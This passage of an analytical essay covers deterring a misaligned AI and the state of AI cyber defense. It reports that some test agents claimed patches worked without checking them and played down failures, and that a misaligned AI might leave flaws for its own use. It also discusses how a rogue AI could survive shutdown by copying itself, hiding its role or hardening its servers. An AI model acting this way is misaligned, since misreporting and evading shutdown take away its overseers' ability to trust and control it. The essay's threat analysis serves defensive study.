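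The comparison understates the defender's loss if its government would have concentrated computing even without an attack. In that case the leading company gains no extra computing from the response to the strike and loses 80% of its capacity. The same fears that lead one state to attack could easily lead the other to take control of its AI industry beforehand, so the model may overstate how much concentrating computing after a strike would help. Concentration also takes the computing that the company gains away from customers.

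Such an attack would be very hard to carry out. The model's author expects a serious attempt to involve several dozen targets, some needing more than one hit, inside a country that has nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on the United States would be almost infeasible, because China would have more to destroy and less ability to strike far from home. The attack would also harm China's own supply of imported chips.

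The strike model covers only attacks on computing. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) includes a diagram of how states could weaken a rival's electricity, water, data and skilled workforce as well as its chips. These resources take different amounts of time to expand, and a shortage of one can leave the others idle. A country might replace its chips in a year and then wait much longer for the power to run them. Clancy and Naugle don't estimate any delays, so it is unclear from their work how much an attack on several of these resources would add to the strike model's three years.

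### When the defender is an AI

The model's results depend on the defender continuing to build after the attack. Its author acknowledges that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for billion-dollar buildings that someone might bomb, and assumes that the government would step in. A misaligned AI fighting people would not have that support unless it had captured a government or won one over.

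In the doubling example, the defender recovered its original capacity in 11 months only because construction crews and chip factories kept working as before. Under a boycott, an AI's 90% loss would last until the boycott ended, and over three years the AI would lose the equivalent of 2.7 years of its original computing. People could therefore do far more lasting damage to an AI that depended on them than one state could do to another with the same weapons.

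Concentrating computing would also be harder for an AI than for a government. A government can order companies to hand over their machines, but an AI would have to hack, buy or seize them. A government also has territory, an army and often nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If the AI ran on data centers in a country that opposed it, the authorities there could cut the power without using missiles. The situation would be very different if a nuclear-armed government protected the AI. If its data centers were spread over many countries, a single government that refused to help shut them down could leave it with a refuge.

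Other differences favor the AI. The strike model measures how long it takes to build a more capable system, but an AI that is already capable may only need to keep running. If it runs as a million copies and an attack destroys 90% of its computing power, it still has 100,000 copies, which work more slowly as a group but have the same knowledge. An attack that delayed the next training run by two years might not interrupt an operation already under way.

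The surviving computing would also be more useful to the AI than to a company that still had to serve customers. As Vox points out, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers at once, and an AI trying to avoid shutdown could quickly copy itself to other servers it had access to. To disable it, people would have to stop every copy that could keep running or make more copies, so destroying a large share of the world's computing would not be enough if even one such copy survived.

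The three-year figure is therefore a poor estimate of C, the loss an AI should expect from retaliation. It is too low for an AI that can't rebuild without human help, and it may be too high for one that has already trained everything it needs.

### Emergency options against a running AI

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the harder case, in which an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. The AI can operate without human maintenance. Vermeer examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He leaves out missile strikes on computing and power infrastructure because an initial look suggested they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

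One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer finds the pulse's effect on computers highly uncertain, and people could settle the question only by exploding such a weapon. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large data centers may block more of it than most buildings. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 explosions. The attack would probably severely damage power grids, which people need at least as much as the AI does, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for the start of a nuclear war.

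Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. The internet has few central points to switch off. It includes more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as private links and satellites. Some ways of interrupting traffic might work for a time, but Vermeer expects a capable AI to get around them. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from every infected machine without using the internet to organize the work.

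The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with specialized AI. One kind of program would copy itself widely and use up the computing that the rogue AI needed, while another would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, though nobody has built them. Human defenders could give a hunting program whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into. But a program independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

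Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably offer no reliable solution. He recommends planning with other countries in advance and, above all, preventing such a crisis. The paper is a preliminary analysis of three options, with no simulation or test. He chose an extreme case and excluded more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, which he suggests would be better where people know which sites to target. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already spread, and much less to one that still depends on a few large buildings.

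Hardening would affect the three options differently. It would make little difference to an internet shutdown, which is difficult mainly because the network has so many routes. Better shielding would protect computers from a pulse but do nothing to restore the public grid. Software defenses could hinder human plans the most, because Vermeer's specialized programs have to break into machines that the rogue AI controls. He notes that the resource-consuming kind would work only if the AI had not already made those machines immune. An AI that was very good at finding and patching vulnerabilities might do that, which would defeat the option he considers most promising.

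These measures are also poor threats, because an AI might doubt that a government would wreck its own power grid or communications unless its survival were at stake. Smaller acts of expropriation could then go unpunished.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Whether officials would retaliate depends partly on how they behave in a confusing crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

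Fifty people took part across the four groups. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of whom had held senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third had only one.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players had to recommend a response before anyone knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

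All four groups spent time discussing who had carried out the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would quickly need China's help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading, which the United States could hardly request while mobilizing against China.

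This difficulty is specific to retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state can deter a rival's AI project without anyone proving who would sabotage it, since the project's owner already knows what it could lose. But people who want to punish an AI must first know that an AI attacked them, and preferably which one. If they identified the attacker in time half as often, C would halve. An AI could therefore benefit as much from hiding its role as from hardening its data centers, and probably with fewer resources.

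The players looked for steps that would help regardless of who the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the cyber defenses of essential services and military systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Hardening was one of their first choices for protecting people, and it would lower p, the AI's chance of success.

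The players were much less sure that they could shut machines down. Every group questioned whether the government could switch off large numbers of connected machines or do so selectively. The players didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or what the wider cost of turning them off would be. Private companies own many of these systems, and some come from foreign manufacturers, so the government would need their cooperation. Some players suggested physical shutdown switches, partly because an attacker might have taken over the software controls, but players in two groups worried about the effect on security and civil rights. An authorized shutdown can fail because nobody has arranged in advance who will carry it out.

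Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the second turn. This is weak evidence about what would happen in reality, because RAND decided how far the AI had spread and did not model how much computing the players' decisions would disable. The evidence that attribution causes trouble is stronger, since attribution problems delayed four quite different groups.

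The players also wanted to know what the AI was trying to achieve and how to talk to it. Deterrence also requires knowing both, since a threat works only if the AI receives it and cares about the loss. In the second turn, the players had no way to find out either.

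## Controlled tests of AI cyber defense

Vermeer's most promising option, a program that hunts down a rogue AI, fails if the AI has already fixed the security flaws in its machines. Researchers can directly test how well AI fixes such flaws by planting one in a program, giving the program to an AI and checking its response.

### How an AI defender repairs a program

A program that reads image files might set aside 1,000 bytes of memory and then receive a 2,000-byte file. If the program doesn't check the length, the extra bytes overwrite neighboring memory, which may crash the program or let an attacker take control of it.

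An AI defender starts by searching for flaws like this. One method is fuzzing, in which ordinary software feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Another is to have a language model read the code and look for a missing check. The model can also improve fuzzing by writing inputs that fit a complicated file format, which random data almost never does.

The defender then confirms the flaw by producing an input that triggers it. A sanitizer, a tool that monitors the program's memory use, reports the resulting error. This step filters out false alarms, which would waste programmers' time.

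Writing a patch can be hard because a program often crashes far from the mistake that caused the crash. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a flaw in software that runs Ruby programs. One part of the software packed data incorrectly, and another part crashed when it read the data. An AI agent added a check where the crash happened. This stopped the reported crash but left the packing wrong, so similar commands could still trigger the flaw.

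Next, the defender rebuilds the program, retries the triggering input and runs the project's tests to see whether everything else still works. More careful systems also try variations of the input. If anything fails, the AI revises the patch and repeats the process.

Finally, someone has to install the patch on working machines, a step most tests leave out. In a data center, this may mean restarting busy servers or waiting for the maker of a cooling controller to approve the change. Producing a fix has also been slow. Security vendors took 52 days on average in 2021, according to figures that Shen and colleagues cite.

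### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the first large test of the whole process up to installation. It launched the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 to secure the open-source software behind essential services. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

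The organizers planted 63 flaws in real C and Java programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the models could not have seen them in training. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Late answers earned less, and teams that submitted many wrong answers were penalized.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalist systems together found 54 of the flaws planted in the final (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, which used different programs, systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, and by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 in working software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

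DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each proof, patch, correct judgment of a security alert or correctly linked set of these as a task, so $152 is not the price of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. Much of that money went to several teams solving the same problems, so a single good system would cost less.

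The teams' success depended on AI much more for repairing flaws than for finding them. Language models wrote the patches, but the search would still have been useful, though weaker, without AI. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, later ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs without a language model and found 34 of the 63 flaws. The teams found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, largely thanks to language models.

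Reliability mattered as much as skill. Three systems largely stopped scoring partway through the competition, and two of those failures may have happened because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues think a system that ran fairly simple methods reliably could have placed in the top three.

Even the leading teams often produced wrong patches. About 16% of the winning team's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were incorrect. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to Claude Code, a general programming agent, experts who read the patches that passed every automatic check found that 38% were wrong. An operator who relied on those checks alone would have believed that the flaws were fixed.

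### Repair tests in 2026

Newer models are very good at repairing a flaw once it has been pointed out. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) collected 920 past flaws from 139 open-source projects, and a typical project had more than 600,000 lines of code. Three models released after DARPA's final repaired 83–87% of the flaws when they were given an input that triggered a crash. When they had to find the flaw first, they succeeded in 38–66% of cases.

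Even in those successes, the agents often repaired a different flaw from the one the researchers had in mind. Their patches stopped the crash the researchers were targeting in only 16–22% of cases. These repairs still improved the programs, but a defender worried about one dangerous flaw can't assume that an AI will find it.

Stopping a crash is also a weak test of a repair. Shen and colleagues gave 11 AI agents 213 repair tasks in which the mistake was in a different part of the code from the crash. They ran each patched program on many related inputs and compared its behavior with that of a correctly repaired version. The best agent stopped the original crash in 97% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 59%. About 7% of the patches that passed still left part of the underlying mistake in place, which lowers the share of tasks fully repaired to roughly 55%.

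Failed fixes usually added a narrow check that blocked one way of triggering the bug but left others open. Some agents got rid of the bug by removing a feature. In a program that analyzes network traffic, one agent stopped a memory error by deleting the whole section of code that extracted details of encrypted connections. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task improved the best agent's score by only about two points. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

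Some of the agents' success may come from remembering published fixes. On an older test, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' fixes. They therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and changed the surrounding code. Memory may matter less than the resemblance suggests, because Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between flaws published before and after a model's training data ended. Patches can also look alike because there is sometimes only one obvious way to add a missing check.

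*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), from the company Collinear AI, is the broadest recent test. The researchers planted flaws of 185 types in real programs written in eight programming languages. The agents received the code and a description of likely threats, but no hint of what was wrong or where. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of first attempts, at an average cost of $1.85 each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 58% at four cents each, so an operator could afford to check its code after every change.

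Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79% of the tasks when given four attempts at each. That figure is less useful to a defender, who must know which of the four patches to install. The researchers could tell which patches worked because they had already written attacks for each planted flaw.

A 67% success rate also leaves many flaws in place. If a program has ten serious flaws and an AI has an independent 67% chance of removing each one, it has about a 2% chance of removing all ten. That chance rises to 60% at a 95% success rate per flaw, and to 90% at 99%. A defender can do well without removing every flaw, since an attacker still has to find those that remain, but the last few percentage points of the success rate add much more protection than the first few.

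### Rewriting programs in safer languages

Another approach is to write software in a language that prevents most memory errors. C lets a program write outside the memory set aside for it, and about 70% of reported vulnerabilities in some critical systems involve memory errors in C or C++. Rust, a newer language, has a compiler (the tool that turns code into a working program) that rejects most such errors before the program runs. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, says that rewriting all C and C++ code in safe Rust would eliminate overflows like the one in the image program and errors in which a program uses memory it has already released.

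The obstacle has been labor. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. He manages a DARPA program in which six teams are trying to automate the work. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, the goal is code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. By early 2026 the teams had tried their tools on small, specially written programs, and Wallach thought it was too soon to name a leader.

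Outside that program, the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude in May 2026 to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Claude converted 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner had expected the work to take a small team a year. At the industry estimate of $1,000 a line, it would have cost more than $500 million, which seems far too high for software like Bun.

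Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, but the Rust version is in use. Willison (2026) found signs of it in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Sumner had Claude write a guide to the conversion and try it on three files before starting on the other 1,445. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the code and two others tried to find errors in it. The reviewers caught, for example, a mistake that would have freed the same memory twice. Rust's compiler had accepted the code because it couldn't check what an outside library would do with that memory.

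Bun also had tests with about a million checks, written in a language that the conversion didn't affect. Many older programs have no such tests. Wallach thinks showing that a translation behaves like the original is harder than producing the translation. This may be especially difficult for the software in an old power or cooling controller, because the code is the only complete description of what the software should do.

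*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports progress with C interpreters, which are programs that run code written in other languages. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its protections, and safe Rust is code that leaves them on. Sumner's team kept the old code's structure and left much of the work of reducing unsafe sections until after the release.

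Wallach points out that a memory-safe program can still misread a document or a command, and that rewriting software does not prevent attacks that exploit the timing of a processor. Rust programs can also crash, as happened in an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. A crash may be enough for an attacker who only wants to interrupt a data center's work.

### Proving that code is correct

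Formal verification proves that a program does what its specification requires. *AlgoVeri* (2026) separates the work into the code, the specification and the proof. For example, the specification for a search program might require it to return an item's position if the item is on the list and report its absence otherwise. The proof has to cover every possible list, not just the ones someone tested.

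AI is unusually well suited to proving code correct because a simple program can check the proof. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) uses Lean, a proof language with a small, well-examined checker. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so a language model can keep trying until one passes. The system solved 62% of 77 tasks based on classic algorithms. An earlier model, Gemini 3 Flash, had solved 8% in Lean and 40% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proof. The two systems differ in both model and method, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the improvement.

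*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports computer-checked proofs for more than thirty algorithms, some of them difficult, with people reviewing the work. These algorithms are small compared with the software that runs a data center. Larger programs have been verified, including the operating-system core seL4 and the C compiler CompCert, but *VeriSoftBench* (2026) describes the effort of writing proofs as the main bottleneck. If AI removes that bottleneck, operators could use formal verification far more widely. RAND's proposal for highly secure data centers already includes formal verification.

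A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and the specification may leave out something important. Suppose an operator specifies only that a controller must never let the chips exceed a certain temperature. A controller that switches off every server meets that specification. Adding a rule that the servers must keep running fixes that mistake, but someone has to think of it, and an AI that writes both the code and the specification could make the same mistake in both.

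The proof also depends on the hardware working as described. It doesn't cover a failed temperature sensor, a processor that leaks information through its timing, or any unverified software on the same machine. It also doesn't prevent people from misusing a system that works as specified. A verified login system will admit an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password, and a verified cooling controller will stop when an insider gives the command.

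### Defending a network during an attack

Some attackers will get in anyway, so researchers also test whether AI can stop them from spreading. The simplest automated defenders follow a fixed script. Others plan from a model of the network or learn by trial and error in a simulation. *COHORT* (2026) explains that defenders trained by trial and error are hard to understand and hard to move to a different network, and that language models could help with both problems.

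*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested AI defenders in 18 trials on a small business network against an attack modeled on the criminal group DarkSide. The defenders contained the attack 13 times by blocking network traffic. In four trials the system rejected the AI's report because it didn't fit the required format, and in one the AI chose to do nothing. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 90%. The formatting failures are probably easier to fix than the bad decision.

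The test format deliberately let the AI see only selected records and request only actions on an approved list. A defender limited in this way is much less likely to lock out the data center's owner, so operators could use AI against intruders without giving it control over authorized shutdown. However, it can't take other actions when the approved ones aren't enough.

*BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defender for networks that include industrial equipment, which makes it more relevant to power and cooling. Fixed rules deal quickly with obvious threats, while a language model connects weaker clues from different machines. On working test networks, the model contained attacks that the rules alone could not, without making the rules less effective. Other software had to condense the security logs first because the raw logs were too large and messy for the model. The scoring also counts harm done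 by the defense, which is sensible for a data center because disconnecting healthy servers loses computing time, just as an attack does.

### The same skill in attack

An AI that can find a flaw in order to repair it can also find one in order to use it. The tests by Shi and colleagues measure both abilities on the same programs:

| Model | Proved a flaw | Proved and repaired a flaw | Repaired a flaw it was shown |
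|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 66% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 44% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 38% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 66% | 63% | 86% |

Models that could prove a flaw could nearly always patch it well enough to pass these tests, and the two abilities rose together. Shi and colleagues tested a slightly older set of models on a smaller collection of flaws, and the best scores were 30% for proving a flaw and 23% for proving and repairing one. The gap was wider in DARPA's final, a government test, where entrants found 86% of flaws and patched 68%. Proving a flaw in these tests means causing a crash, which is well short of a successful attack on a company.

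Attackers can confirm success more easily than defenders can. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that an attack is proven when it works, whereas a patch may stop one attack and leave others open. Defenders have the advantage of going first. They have the source code and can search it for flaws before the program is in use, and no attacker can exploit a flaw they have removed.

If both sides use the same AI, the defender should therefore remove many of the flaws that the attacker would have found. But different models miss different things. Of the 250 tasks in the Collinear AI test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 that GPT-6 Astra never solved in four attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A defender that relied on one model would leave flaws that an attacker could find with the other, so using both is an obvious precaution.

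The danger for people trying to deter a misaligned AI is that it could be far more skilled than they are. It would then be able to fix almost every flaw they could find in its data centers while still breaking into theirs.

### From test programs to a working data center

Most of these tests use open-source programs with at least one flaw known to the researchers. A data center also runs closed software from many suppliers, some of it inside industrial equipment that is hard to update. Even the Collinear AI test covers only 183 of the 956 weaknesses in the standard catalog. It leaves out 102 that concern hardware design, as well as malicious code planted on purpose, which an insider might leave behind.

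The tests also rely on the defender having good intentions. Shi and colleagues saw agents claim that patches had worked without checking them, and play down failures. If a misaligned AI left a flaw for its own use, the tests would catch it only if the researchers were looking for that flaw.

Test networks are small, and the attackers in them usually keep to a plan. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how AI attackers fare against defenses that respond, and cites evidence that success on separate tasks poorly predicts success in a complete operation. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a better comparison, in which the same AI attacker enters a network with and without AI defenders. Even this comparison leaves out bribing a technician or cutting a power line, which real attackers can do if they find the software too well defended.

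None of the tests measures lost compute-time. They give the same credit for repairing an image reader as for repairing a power controller, though only a flaw in the controller could stop a whole site. They also score each program separately, while a company may run the same AI-written software at all its sites. If ten sites use the same controller, a good patch protects all of them, but an attacker who finds a flaw the AI overlooked could stop all ten on the same day.

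## The record of AI cyber defense in systems in use

In 2026 AI systems found flaws in working software much faster than people could fix them. The largest effort was Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April. About 50 partners, including Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, used Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to search their own software for flaws before attackers had a model as capable.

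Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. In a test of the same model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities in partners' systems between April and July. Much of that software is private, so outsiders can't check how many flaws the partners fixed.

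Google has run similar tools for longer. Its Big Sleep agent found its first previously unknown flaw in real software in late 2024. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found a flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers knew about, in time to stop them from using it. CodeMender, a Google agent that writes patches, contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, and people reviewed each one. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its equivalent, Codex Security, had flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems in a month, far more than CodeMender's total, which counts finished repairs.

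### From finding to fixing

The public record is best for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic used Claude to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running count, which stood as follows on November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside reviewers checked it | 6,376 |
| Reviewers confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
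| Anthropic told the project's maintainers | About 5,000 |
| Anthropic marked it as fixed | 217 |

The first three figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The later stages aren't all exact subsets of the earlier ones, because Anthropic sent some unchecked reports to maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) who had asked for them.

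Seven months after Anthropic's Glasswing project began, maintainers had apparently left most of the flaws reported to them unfixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, which is about 4% of the roughly 5,000 flaws that Anthropic had reported. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is unfair, since nobody had checked most of the findings and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The true share is probably higher than 4%, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed patches by late November, or about 12%.

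The security writer Bruce Schneier also doubted the data, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to judge its results. Anthropic says it withheld them because publishing a flaw before people have installed the fix would help attackers.

Human review and patching are the main bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that by October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000. Maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did not have to wait for outside volunteers and moved much faster. They used another Anthropic tool, Claude Security, to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

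### What the reports look like to a maintainer

The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, publish their own counts. Curl runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*.

In 2025, fewer than one in 20 of the security reports curl received described a real vulnerability, according to Security.NL's Dutch article *Curl ontving als gevolg van AI bijna alleen nog maar fake bugmeldingen*. AI tools had invented many of the rest. By spring 2026, about 15% were real, and reports arrived every day instead of every 50 hours, according to the Swedish Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. In late October, about ten arrived each day for several days. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote that month in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that the invented reports had practically disappeared and that AI had helped produce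 all of the hundreds of recent reports.

Better reports increased the curl team's workload because the team could no longer dismiss most of them. It refused vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, except from paying customers. In October it began to handle minor flaws in public so that anyone could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls this change part of a survival strategy.

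In November Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg 2026) explains that some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later.

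In an earlier check of the same service, professional testers examined 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical in 48 projects and found only one invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). This is compatible with the worse result for curl, because researchers had already searched curl heavily, its maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, and Claude had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low severity.

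Some of those ordinary bugs could still matter in a data center, where a crash alone can stop work. But Stenberg notes that AI tends to find bugs that no user has run into, so fixing all 36 might not prevent any outages.

### One flaw's route to a repair

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes where time goes after someone reports a flaw in curl. A team member usually replies within an hour, and several members then take between a few hours and several days to decide whether the flaw is real. They agree on its severity with the person who reported it and write a first patch. Unless the flaw is serious, the team holds the announcement for the next scheduled release. Releases normally come about eight weeks apart, so a fix that just misses one can wait longer than it took to write. Companies that build curl into their own products must then update those products,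 and their customers must install the updates.

Delay is more dangerous now that a newly found flaw is less likely to remain secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different AI models increasingly find the same flaws. Anthropic will therefore publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, from January 2027. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-management program HAProxy, argues in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that secrecy is pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, because someone else may publish them the next day.

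A shorter disclosure deadline pressures slow suppliers, but it also gives attackers the details sooner if the supplier misses it. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure. Many power and cooling controllers would presumably qualify, so known flaws in them may stay unfixed the longest.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026 researchers from OpenAI and the security companies Calif and Wiz reported two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The flaws let an outsider take control of a web server without logging in, and the faulty code was decades old. According to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz's researchers said that a working attack needed a chain of steps near the limit of what people could manage without help, and that AI had made it much easier to build.

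PHP's developers planned to publish the fixes on October 22, but details leaked on October 20, so they released them a day early. Pentest-Tools.com's *PHP2Shell* reports that scanning for vulnerable servers began five and a half hours before the fixes came out. AWS had seen an attack on one of its decoy servers as early as October 17, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell*. Either word had spread before the public leak or someone had found the flaws independently.

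The patches were ready quickly, and the companies that package Linux, the operating system on most servers, received them before the public did. Server owners then had to find and update every copy of PHP they ran, including copies inside old internal tools, and restart the affected programs. One volunteer-run source of PHP packages had no update ready that day. PHP's developers no longer support versions 7.4 to 8.1, and for these they published only code that owners could build themselves. They published nothing for versions 5.4 to 7.3. Some devices with PHP built in will probably never receive a fix.

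British and European Union security agencies advised owners who couldn't update promptly to consider disconnecting their systems, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*. A company that disconnects a fifth of its servers for two days loses 0.11% of its computing time for the year, even if nobody attacks it.

AWS reported on October 21 that attackers were exploiting the flaws broadly, but Pentest-Tools.com notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had not added them to its catalog of exploited flaws by the next day. The catalog may have lagged behind events, so the scale of the attacks is hard to judge. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, blocked the known forms of attack for all its customers, including those who had not yet updated.

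Less than a month later, the developers of PHP, which runs a large part of the web, released another set of critical fixes. One of the new flaws bypassed the October repair, so everyone who had hurried to update had to hurry to do it again, as the Czech site Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* explains. Incomplete repairs were also common in the controlled tests.

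### Time to exploit and time to patch

Two other emergencies in 2026 show how little warning defenders get:

| Software | First known attack | Progress of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| cPanel, a program for managing web servers | 64 days before the patch | Vendor may have had a report two weeks before the patch |
| WordPress, a program for running websites | About 90 minutes after the patch | About one in five affected sites unpatched after five weeks |
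| PHP | Four days before the patch | No official fix for the oldest versions |

Attackers had been using the cPanel flaw since February 23, and the patch came out on April 28. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) cites an industry source who said that cPanel first responded to the report of the flaw by saying that nothing was wrong. Other accounts differ on when the company knew. If the source is right, the slow step was persuading the company that the flaw existed. A working demonstration, which AI now often supplies, might have shortened that step.

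The WordPress times come from separate sources that observe different parts of the internet. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports attempts within about 90 minutes of the July patch. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild* reports that its sensors detected the first probe the following morning and that mass exploitation began less than two days after the patch. The estimate of unpatched sites comes from a hosting company, in Falcon Internet's *wp2shell*, and is only a rough guide, but it is high for software that can often update itself.

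The time from patch to exploitation was shrinking before AI models could do much of the work. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, put the average at 63 days in 2018–19 and five days in 2023. A patch helps attackers because they can compare the old code with the new and see what the developers changed. AI makes that comparison easier.

If an operator updates its machines at an even rate over 30 days and attacks begin two days after the patch comes out, the average machine is open to attack for about 13 days. If the operator finishes in three days, the average falls to four hours. If attackers learn about the flaw from the patch, finding the flaw a month earlier changes neither figure. Using AI to find flaws can therefore leave a slow operator worse off, because attackers can learn about a flaw from each new patch and use it against machines that haven't been updated.

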